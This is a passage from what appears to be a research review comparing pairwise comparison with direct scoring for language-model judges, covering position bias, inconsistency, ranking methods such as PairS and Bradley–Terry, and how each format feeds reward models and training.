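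Reduced random error explains the results of the test with deliberately worse replies less well. If the judge gave a confident tone the same weight in both formats, the tone should have lowered accuracy in direct scoring as well as in comparison, but scoring accuracy hardly changed. Comparison therefore seems both to reduce random error and to make the judge give more weight to style, as joint evaluation can do in people.

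Comparison should help most when the texts are similar in style and differ in substance. For example, two summaries from versions of the same model may read alike, but only one may mention a key fact. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) cites Tripathi and colleagues' warning but still used comparison, for a related reason. It measured small changes in the values that a model's replies express. These changes produced win rates of 55% to 65% in comparisons but barely affected scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

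Style should matter most when the replies are about equally good, or when the worse one has been written or selected for its appeal. If two replies are equally good, a judge forced to choose has to rely on something other than quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of replies differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average, yet it still picked winners when comparing them. A tie is more informative than an arbitrary winner in such cases. Scoring also suits narrow criteria, such as following formatting rules, because the judge can check each reply on its own.

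Jeong and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how common misleading replies would have to be before scoring became the better choice. GPT-4 gained 7.3 points from comparison on ordinary pairs and lost 5.0 on adversarial ones. If a share a of the pairs is adversarial, the formats are equally accurate when

7.3 × (1 − a) = 5.0 × a

which gives a share of about 59%. The same calculation gives 43% for GPT-3.5, 29% for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4o. Replies this misleading are probably much rarer in ordinary chatbot evaluations, but they could become common if developers repeatedly select replies that the judge likes. Scoring has weaknesses of its own against texts written to deceive the judge, so switching formats would not be a complete defence.

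## Are a model's choices consistent with one another?

A judge contradicts itself if it prefers Summary 1 when that summary comes first in the prompt and Summary 2 after the two swap places. It can also give different answers to the same prompt, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. All of these inconsistencies can be detected without human labels. They limit a judge's accuracy, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. If a judge changes its choice with the order on 40% of pairs, it is right in exactly one of the two orders on those pairs, so its agreement with people over both orders can't exceed 80% (60% + 20%).

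### The order of the texts

Liusie and colleagues measured position bias by having models compare every pair of SummEval summaries in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first summary 50% of the time, but with one prompt about fluency, FlanT5-11B chose it only 13% of the time. A judge that chooses the same summary in both orders will have chosen the first-listed one exactly once, so FlanT5-11B was consistent on at most 26% of pairs.

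Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a model's position bias. When Llama2-chat-7B judged which summary was more consistent with its source, it chose the first one 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% with another. The second prompt differed only in labelling the source "Passage" and adding the words "relative to the passage".

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose a judge that favours whichever summary comes second gives summary X a 0.3 probability of being better when X comes first and 0.9 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so X is counted as the better summary.

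Liusie and colleagues also tried changing the decision threshold. The first text normally wins if its probability exceeds 0.5, but they replaced 0.5 with whatever value made the first text win half of all comparisons. In the example, the first text has a probability of 0.3 when it is X and 0.1 when it is the other summary, so a threshold of 0.2 selects X both times. Finding the threshold requires no human labels, and afterwards each pair needs to be judged in only one order. The method assumes that the better text comes first about half the time, which random ordering ensures.

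On SummEval, averaged over two prompts and four qualities, the results were:

| Judge | First summary chosen | Agreement, threshold of 0.5 | Agreement, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 42% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| FlanT5-11B | 21% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 40% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 28% | 66.1% | 69.6% |

More biased judges gained more from debiasing. In both families the larger model was more biased, which may be why FlanT5-11B often did no better than FlanT5-3B. Full rankings improved less than single choices. When every pair appears in both orders, each summary is in the favoured position equally often, so much of the bias already cancels out. Over several datasets, the average rank correlation rose from 44.7 to 48.5 for FlanT5-11B and by no more than 1.2 points for the other models.

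### Position bias in recent judges

Newer judges are generally less biased, but they vary widely. Norman and colleagues measured how often each judge chose the first answer on MT-Bench. The rate was 0.2 points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They had predicted that three reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, would all stay within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8.

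A judge can choose each position half the time and still change its verdict when the answers are swapped, because errors toward one position can offset errors toward the other. Counting these changes is therefore useful too. Zarei and colleagues gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries each and did not allow ties. Swapping the summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict on 50% of pairs, and strong position bias can push the rate higher. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on WP-Bench, one of its datasets.

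The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues, among others, mostly found a preference for the first text, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges tended to prefer the second on SummEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one. The corresponding counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were much more balanced, at 68 and 38.

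Much of the inconsistency occurs on pairs that are hard to separate. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them, and found position bias mostly where the two texts were close in difficulty. Across judges, how well a judge's full ranking matched the teachers' correlated strongly with its consistency on pairs that were far apart (0.90) but only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25). Inconsistent choices between nearly equal texts do little harm to a ranking, but a judge that chooses inconsistently between a good text and a bad one probably can't tell them apart.

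Allowing a judge to answer "equal" can raise its measured consistency without making its judgments more useful. For example, a judge that rated every pair equal would be perfectly consistent. Zarei and colleagues therefore report the share of pairs with the same winner in both presentation orders separately from the share rated "equal" in both.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that the order of the grade descriptions affects direct scoring. They put each grade in each position equally often, so an unbiased judge would pick the grade in any given position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the grade listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging scores over several random orders helped the strongly biased judges agree with people, and three orders gave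 about two-thirds of the benefit of ten.

### Asking the same question again

Most chatbots add some randomness to their output, so a judge may change its answer even if nothing in the prompt changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good replies to each of 29 questions 50 times, and also scored each reply 50 times. The flip rate for a question is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

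flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, so if 43 of 50 runs favour reply A, it is 14%. The average over both judges was 13.6%, but few questions were near that figure. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Each judge also had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

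The order of the replies varied at random between runs, so these rates combine position bias with randomness in the output. Removing the deliberate randomness from the output lowered the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remainder to small numerical variations in OpenAI's service. If the order still varied in those runs, position bias could also explain it.

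Like GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between replies it scored nearly equally, on average 0.36 points apart out of 10. The paper concludes that a forced choice amplifies differences that may not exist. That fits the questions where the winner kept changing, but not those where the same reply won all 50 times. On those questions, the judge had a stable preference that barely showed in its scores, though it may have been a preference for something irrelevant.

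For these closely matched replies, a single choice was probably easier to reproduce than a preference inferred from two single scores. A reply's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. With a true gap of 0.36 and normally distributed errors, the reply with the higher average would get the higher score only about 66% of the time when each is scored once.

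Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more stable. One run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and eleven about 95%. The benefit depends on how divided the judge is. If it favours one reply with probability 0.9, a vote of three runs picks that reply 97% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, a vote of eleven runs picks it only 75% of the time. Voting doesn't remove differences between prompts or between judges. Changing the wording of the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

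### Choices that form a cycle

Choices are intransitive if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but then C to A. This can happen without any randomness. Suppose three summaries rank as follows on three qualities:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Conciseness | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares three summaries, A, B and C, two at a time on coverage, conciseness and accuracy, and picks whichever wins on more of these qualities. It can prefer A to B (on coverage and conciseness), B to C (on coverage and accuracy) and C to A (on accuracy and conciseness). Direct scoring can't produce such a cycle if each text gets one score, because numbers always have an order.

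Tripathi and colleagues looked for intransitivity in UltraFeedback, a large collection of replies to varied requests. They found it in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with the 70B version. They varied the order of the replies to reduce position bias.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined how the rate depends on the judge and on how similar the texts are. They took replies from three chatbots at a time to the requests in AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and had each judge compare every pair twice in each order. The share of requests with intransitive preferences was:

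| Quality of the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best far ahead of two similar ones | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar ones far ahead of the worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Three choices have eight possible combinations, two of which are cycles, so a judge choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that, and the order of the replies affected at least one of its three choices on more than 96% of requests. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when the order affected none of its choices, so position bias is not the only cause. Its standard probably shifted from one pair to the next, as in the example of three qualities.

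A remedy for one kind of inconsistency can make another worse. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced position bias but increased intransitivity (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Allowing ties increased both. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Adding a checklist of requirements slightly reduced intransitivity.

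### Contradictions that involve ties

Wang and colleagues, in *TrustJudge*, also count it as intransitive when the judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. Most of the violations they found were of this kind. It is debatable whether this is a fault. If three summaries have qualities of 4.2, 3.9 and 3.6, and the judge can't detect differences below 0.4, it should call the neighbours equal and still prefer the first to the third. This limit would not explain a cycle of strict preferences.

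Many of the ties came from recording a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. Wang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders and take the largest total. If the judge gives X a 0.7 chance of winning, Y 0.2 and a tie 0.1 in one order, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the other, the totals are 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and X wins. The share of sets of replies with at least one violation fell sharply:

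| | Four replies, usual method | Four replies, summed probabilities | Five replies, usual method | Five replies, summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

These rates look high next to those for three chatbots partly because a set of four replies contains four groups of three, a set of five contains ten, and a violation in any group makes the whole set count as inconsistent. Some of the improvement is also automatic, since fewer ties leave fewer opportunities for contradictions that involve ties. Agreement with the reference labels rose too, by 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. But this measure counted a tie as an error whenever the reference label had a winner, so breaking ties on those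 pairs could raise the score but not lower it.

Training a model to reason does not guarantee that its choices will be consistent. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made inconsistent choices in 44.6% of sets of four replies, more than twice the rate of the ordinary version.

### What a ranking costs

Ranking texts by comparing every pair takes many more prompts than scoring each text, whether or not the model's choices are consistent. For the 16 summaries of one SummEval passage, scoring takes 16 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 240 in both orders or 120 in one order. For 100 texts, comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900 prompts.

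Each comparison prompt is also longer than a scoring prompt. If a passage has 400 words and each summary has 60, scoring all 16 summaries takes 16 × 460 words of input, or about 7,400. The 240 comparisons take 240 × 520 words, or about 125,000, which is 17 times as much.

The simplest way to rank texts is by win ratio, the share of comparisons each text wins. This works even if some choices form cycles, though three texts in a cycle will tie if they do equally well against all the others. It also doesn't require every possible comparison. Liusie and colleagues found that FlanT5-3B's order for a pair of summaries matched its final order 84% of the time when it ranked only those two, and 94% when it ranked six summaries together. They also found that using a limited number of prompts to compare half as many pairs in both orders, instead of each pair once, lowered rank correlation by only about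 one point.

Leaderboards often compare every chatbot with the same opponent to save prompts. Intransitivity makes this risky. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots in turn as the common opponent, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 leaderboards. Comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4, after correcting for length. To add a new chatbot with fewer comparisons, the researchers match it against opponents near its estimated strength. A chatbot joining a list of 20 then needs to face five opponents instead of the whole list, with nearly the same accuracy.

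### PairS

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of comparisons by sorting. Its method, PairS, builds on merge sort, which combines short ranked lists into longer ones. The judge compares the top texts of two lists, the winner moves to a new list, and this repeats until both lists are empty. Sorting 16 summaries this way takes between 32 and 49 comparisons instead of 240.

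PairS needs fewer comparisons because it assumes transitivity. Once A is above B and B has beaten C, the judge never compares A with C. One wrong choice can therefore go uncorrected, as in SC²'s knockout. To reduce this risk, the fuller version of PairS keeps several possible rankings open. When the judge is confident, PairS keeps only its choice. When the judge's probability is close to 0.5, PairS continues with both possibilities and later drops the less likely ones.

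To decide which ranking is likeliest, one could multiply the probabilities of all the choices it implies:

L(ranking) = ∏ P(i over j), for every text i ranked above a text j

Suppose a model prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.6. These preferences form a cycle. The ranking A, B, C has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.224, because it contradicts only the weakest preference, C over A. The next most likely ranking is C, A, B, at 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.144. This calculation needs every comparison, and the number of possible rankings soon becomes unmanageable. PairS multiplies only the probabilities for neighbours in the ranking. Here that gives 0.56 for A, B, C and 0.48 for C, A, B, so A, B, C is still ranked as most likely.

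Liu and colleagues compared PairS with plain scoring and with G-Eval on SummEval and on Newsroom, another set of news summaries. Averaged over four qualities in each, the rank correlations with human ratings (multiplied by 100) were:

| Judge | SummEval, scoring | SummEval, G-Eval | SummEval, PairS | Newsroom, scoring | Newsroom, G-Eval | Newsroom, PairS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 29.3 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
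| Llama-2-chat 7B | 11.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33.5 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 46.3 | 46.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 63.0 |

PairS led or tied in every row, but not on every quality. On SummEval, direct scoring beat it for consistency with the source when the model was GPT-3.5-turbo (49 against 45) or Mistral 7B (37 against 30). People had given 86.7% of the summaries the top grade for consistency, so most pairs had no real difference in consistency.

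Keeping several candidate rankings open while sorting helps less when the judge is more consistent. Compared with simple merge sort, it raised the SummEval average from 31.5 to 38.3 for GPT-3.5-turbo but only from 50.8 to 51.8 for GPT-4-turbo. Simple merge sort usually matched the performance of Elo ratings with about 30% as many comparisons. Position bias still affects each comparison. Averaging the results from both orders raised Mistral 7B's correlation for coherence from 25.6 to 32.9 but doubled the number of model calls.

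For very large sets, Liu and colleagues first rank a sample of 100 texts. They then place each remaining text by comparing it with the middle text in that ranking, then with the middle text of whichever half it falls in, and so on, which takes about seven comparisons per text.

### Several judges

Several judges together may be more consistent than one if they make different mistakes. Qian, Sun and colleagues (*Who can we trust?*, 2026) had eight small open models compare all the SummEval summaries in both orders. Averaging each summary's probability of winning gave a rank correlation of 45.2 with human ratings. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' probabilities raised it to 49.4.

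The BT-σ method gives each judge its own value of σ, which controls how random the judge's choices are in the Bradley–Terry model. A judge whose probabilities fit the common ranking poorly gets a large σ and has less influence. The method estimates the σ values and the quality of the summaries together, without human labels. Judges with smaller σ values tended to have fewer cycles in their choices (correlation 0.90) and to agree more with people (0.72).

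BT-σ reached 50.5 on SummEval, so the separate weights added only about one point. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and an eighth as many prompts. The jury's advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which judge is best. On the TopicalChat dialogues, the correlation rose from 54.6 with simple averaging to 58.5 with one shared model and 59.8 with BT-σ.

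Without human labels, the method can't distinguish a judge that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues warn that if most of the judges consistently prefer long texts, the final ranking may favour long texts too.

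## Which format gives the better training signal?

Developers can train a model on a judge's choices or its scores, and can convert either into the other before training. Experiments that compare the formats often change the training method too, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

### From verdicts to training

Choices usually enter training through a reward model, which learns to give each text a number. Lee and colleagues train theirs to minimise

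loss = log(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ is the number for the preferred text and r₂ the number for the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. If r₁ is 1.2 and r₂ is 0.2, the reward model gives the judge's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the two numbers reversed, the loss is 1.31. The reward model needs pairs only while it learns. Afterwards it scores texts one at a time, so even a chatbot trained on choices receives a separate score for each reply.

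Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces each r with

β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π₀(y) is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. DPO only needs to know which reply won, which is one reason Shi and colleagues concentrated on pairwise comparison.

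A score can serve directly as the reward, or a reward model can be trained to predict it. Two replies with different scores can also form a preference pair.

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to one request and each reward counts only relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a judge gives four replies a 7 each, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. If one reply gets an 8 instead, its advantage is +1.7 and the others' are −0.6. A three-point gap would produce the same advantages, so a small random difference in scores can have a large effect. Comparisons can enter the formula as win rates. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) describes a baseline in which a reply's reward is the share of comparisons it wins within its group.

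### Choices and scores in the RLAIF experiments

Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, a small model, to write Reddit summaries and helpful replies. People then ranked the outputs of several models side by side. They preferred the trained model to the one it started from at these rates:

| Source of the reward | Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on people's choices | – | 73% | 64% |
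| Reward model trained on the judge's choices | PaLM 2 L (large) | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on the judge's choices | PaLM 2 XS | 68% | – |
| The judge's own scores | PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 66% |

For the last row, the judge scored each new text from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the judge's probability-weighted score, rescaled to the range −1 to 1.

For summaries, the fair comparison is between the two rows with the small judge. The model trained on scores did better by a statistically significant six points. When people compared the two models' summaries side by side, they preferred those from the model trained on scores 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. For helpfulness, the only model trained on choices used the large judge, so the three-point difference could come from the format, the judge or both.

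Even the fair comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judgment format, because the version that uses scores also skips the reward model. Lee and colleagues attribute its better results to skipping that step. A reward model copies its judge imperfectly, and because it learns from texts written before the language model is trained, it becomes less reliable as that model's writing changes.

The format could matter too, since PaLM 2 XS was poor at comparing. Its choices agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. On 56% of pairs, it chose the same position even when the order was reversed, nearly always the second. If its scores were more accurate than its choices, the format alone might explain the gain.

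Another result from the same experiments makes this explanation less likely. Replacing the large judge with the small one lowered agreement by 15 points but the win rate only from 71% to 68%, a difference that could be chance. If accuracy matters so little, more accurate scores would probably not add six points. However, the reward models trained on the two judges' choices differed by only 8 points in agreement (74.2% and 66.4%), so changing the judge was a milder test than the 15-point gap suggests. Two further versions of the experiment would separate the explanations, one with a reward model trained on the judge's scores and one with a judge that compares new texts during training.

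If developers use the judge's scores directly, the judge has to read every text the model writes during training, which is why Lee and colleagues used a small judge. Using a reward model instead lets developers choose a much larger judge, because the judge has to label the pairs only once.

### When ratings and choices disagree

A format could also matter because it produces different preferences, not just noisier ones. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. GPT-3.5 rated each reply from 1 to 7 and separately compared the replies in pairs, and people did the same on a smaller sample. In comparisons, the judge or person could declare a tie, and a choice by GPT-3.5 that changed with the order also counted as one. The preferences from the two formats matched as follows:

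| | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs | People, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 40.6% for people, though they picked opposite winners much less often than they disagreed. Chance alone would give 38% and 33% agreement at the same tie rates, so the formats had little in common here. When both formats named a winner, GPT-3.5 picked the same one only 62% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. Agreement was probably low partly because all the replies came from a single model and were often close in quality.

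The figure for people probably reflects ordinary disagreement more than the format, since people's ratings and choices matched about as well as different people's choices did. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between people's ratings and choices is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).

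Some disagreements came from people applying different standards. In one case, people who compared two replies preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull, while people who rated the replies separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to 553 new requests. People evaluated the picks against replies from an OpenAI model, again in both formats. Compared with a random Alpaca reply, the picks raised the win rate by:

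| | When people chose | When people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Each reward model did better when the evaluation used its own format, but only the model trained on choices had a clear lead. When people rated, the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points, and a win rate over 553 requests has a standard error of about 2 points. The pattern was the same when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator.

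Dropping the ties left about 25,000 of the 46,500 comparisons, so the amount of training data was similar to the 24,600 ratings. The comparisons cost $600 to collect, and the ratings cost $150.

It is hard to test which format trains better because the evaluation has to use one of them, and may favour the model trained on that format. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, people ranked texts side by side, which should have favoured the model trained on choices. The model trained on scores still won, so the evaluation format can't explain its lead.

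### Comparing during training

*MatrixReward* (2026), which trains models on open-ended tasks with rubrics, comes closest to a controlled test. The main version bases its reward on comparisons of replies on each requirement. A variant starts from separate scores but otherwise computes the reward in the same way. Averaged over four benchmarks, the main version reached 63.02 and the variant 57.86. The best of six other methods that score replies separately reached about 56.1, so roughly three-quarters of the main version's lead over that method came from comparing. Comparisons can take more calls to the judge, and the extra judgments may account for part of the difference.

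Both formats can also fail to give a useful training signal. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a system that researches a question and writes a report, first used a judge to mark each requirement as unmet, partly met or met. About half of the reports scored close to the maximum. *QUEST* then used the judge to compare each report with one from a stronger model, but the system lost almost every time at first, so nearly all the rewards were zero. In a method like GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all win or all lose. *QUEST* finally used a different form of pairwise scoring. Comparing a model's replies with one another avoids the problem of constant losses, since the opponents improve along with the model.

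A judge that agrees more often with a trusted standard doesn't always provide a better training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, and used their choices to train story-writing models with DPO. The standard was a separate 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with this standard more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet training on the immediate judges' choices produced better story-writing models in seven of eight settings. With 4-billion-parameter models, the story-writing model trained on the immediate judge's choices peaked at an Elo rating of 961, while the one trained on the reasoning judge's choices peaked at 803 before falling to 501.

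The 32-billion-parameter judge used as the standard may have favoured the quick judges, because it also answered immediately and had the same kind of training. A smaller check with another judge was inconclusive. All of these judges made pairwise comparisons, so the experiment doesn't favour either format, but it weakens any argument that a judge with higher agreement gives a better training signal.

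Better judging also improved training in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Two small models compared their own replies and learned from the choices through DPO. Access to a reference answer had made judges agree more with people. When the two models had this access while judging, they scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard after training than when they judged without it.

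### Judges trained to compare or score

Training can also improve the judge itself. Licht and colleagues trained small models on human comparisons of political texts, using the reward-model loss above. With 2,000 pairs, DeBERTa-v3-large reached rank correlations with the human reference of 0.89 for fear of immigration, 0.89 for negativity and 0.73 for grandstanding. The best results from prompting much larger models to score the texts were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66. DeBERTa needed more data to work well when it was trained to predict numerical scores, even though those scores came from the same human comparisons. Pairs were the better training data here, although the trained model scores one text at a time.

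Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges of both kinds with reinforcement learning on the same 22,000 artificial pairs. The comparing judge earned a reward for choosing the better reply. The scoring judge gave each reply a number from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt and earned a reward if the better reply got the higher number, so it needed no human scores to learn from. On two benchmarks made up mostly of questions with checkable answers, the results were:

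| | Comparing, right in both orders | Scoring, better reply scored higher | Comparing, half credit for flips | Scoring, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B judge | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B judge | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B judge | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B judge | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

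The first two columns show the measure that Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise, and scoring leads or ties in every row. But that measure counts a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as an error, and the comparing judges changed their verdicts more often than the scoring judges tied. The last two columns show the results if a coin toss settles both the changed verdicts and the ties. The formats are then level on PPE Correctness and split the JudgeBench results, which come from only 350 pairs. Neither format is cheaper to run, since each takes two prompts per pair. A judge trained this way seems to do about equally well in either format on questions with right answers, but these results are weaker evidence about judging summaries or general helpfulness.

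Pairs can help a scoring judge even if it also has scores to learn from. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* that labelled replies to different requests differ in many ways at once. If the replies that pass a test for hallucination also happen to be short, the judge may learn to reward shortness. For each labelled reply, the researchers had a model write a second reply to the same request that should receive the opposite label but otherwise stay as similar as possible. They kept the pair only if another model confirmed the difference whichever reply came first.

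They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination and correctness. All the judges evaluated one reply at a time when tested. Their average macro-F1, a measure that gives both labels equal weight, was:

| Training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single replies only | 87.9 |
| Separate judges for pairs and single replies, merged | 86.6 |
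| Both together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone taught the judge little about where to draw the line between pass and fail. Training on both pairs and single labels raised the average by 2.5 points, although it also used more examples. Carefully constructed pairs may be especially useful for teaching a judge to ignore distractor features such as a confident tone, because a feature that both replies share can't explain the labels.

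### What laboratories use

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) favours reward models trained to predict scores on several qualities over models trained on ranked pairs. It argues that score-trained models are better at separating helpfulness from length and at capturing small differences between similar replies.

By *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia had moved to the hybrid format. A judge with 235 billion parameters reads two replies, reasons about both, scores each from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Nvidia uses the individual scores as rewards and turns to the ranking only to break ties:

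new score of reply 1 = s₁ + (3.5 − ranking)

new score of reply 2 = s₂ + (ranking − 3.5)

If both replies score 4 and the ranking is 2, the rewards become 5.5 and 2.5, which are three points apart. Replies that score 5 and 4 stay one point apart, so tied replies can end up further apart than replies with different scores.

The model in training writes 16 replies to each request. Nvidia compares each reply only with the next one, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover all pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a reply's reward is the average of its scores. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to comparing all pairs to keep the quality of the training signal high.

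Other developers use direct scoring because it takes less computation. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, uses scores as rewards to avoid comparing every pair in a large group, though it still trains the scoring model partly on pairs. Comparing each image with only a few others would also reduce computation, but the reward would then depend on which images it was compared with.

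*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) treats absolute scores as hard to define for subjective tasks such as role-playing, and so uses pairwise comparison. The method splits each group of replies into random pairs, judges each pair in both orders, and leaves tied replies out of training. Judging 16 replies this way takes 16 prompts, the same number as scoring each reply once. But each reply has only one opponent, so the second-best reply in the group gets no credit if it is paired with the best.

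*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on coding agents, also uses comparison, after rubric grading brought no clear improvement in preliminary tests. It acknowledges that comparisons lack an absolute scale, so the best of several bad attempts still wins. GRPO also discards the absolute level of scores, so this drawback matters most when developers also use the judge to decide which replies are good enough to keep.

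The main argument for scoring with a rubric is that scores preserve more information than a choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric marks show which requirements a reply met, which a preference doesn't. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses both formats. During training, a model compares pairs of new replies to find requirements that the rubric lacks, and the judge then scores replies against the longer rubric. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.
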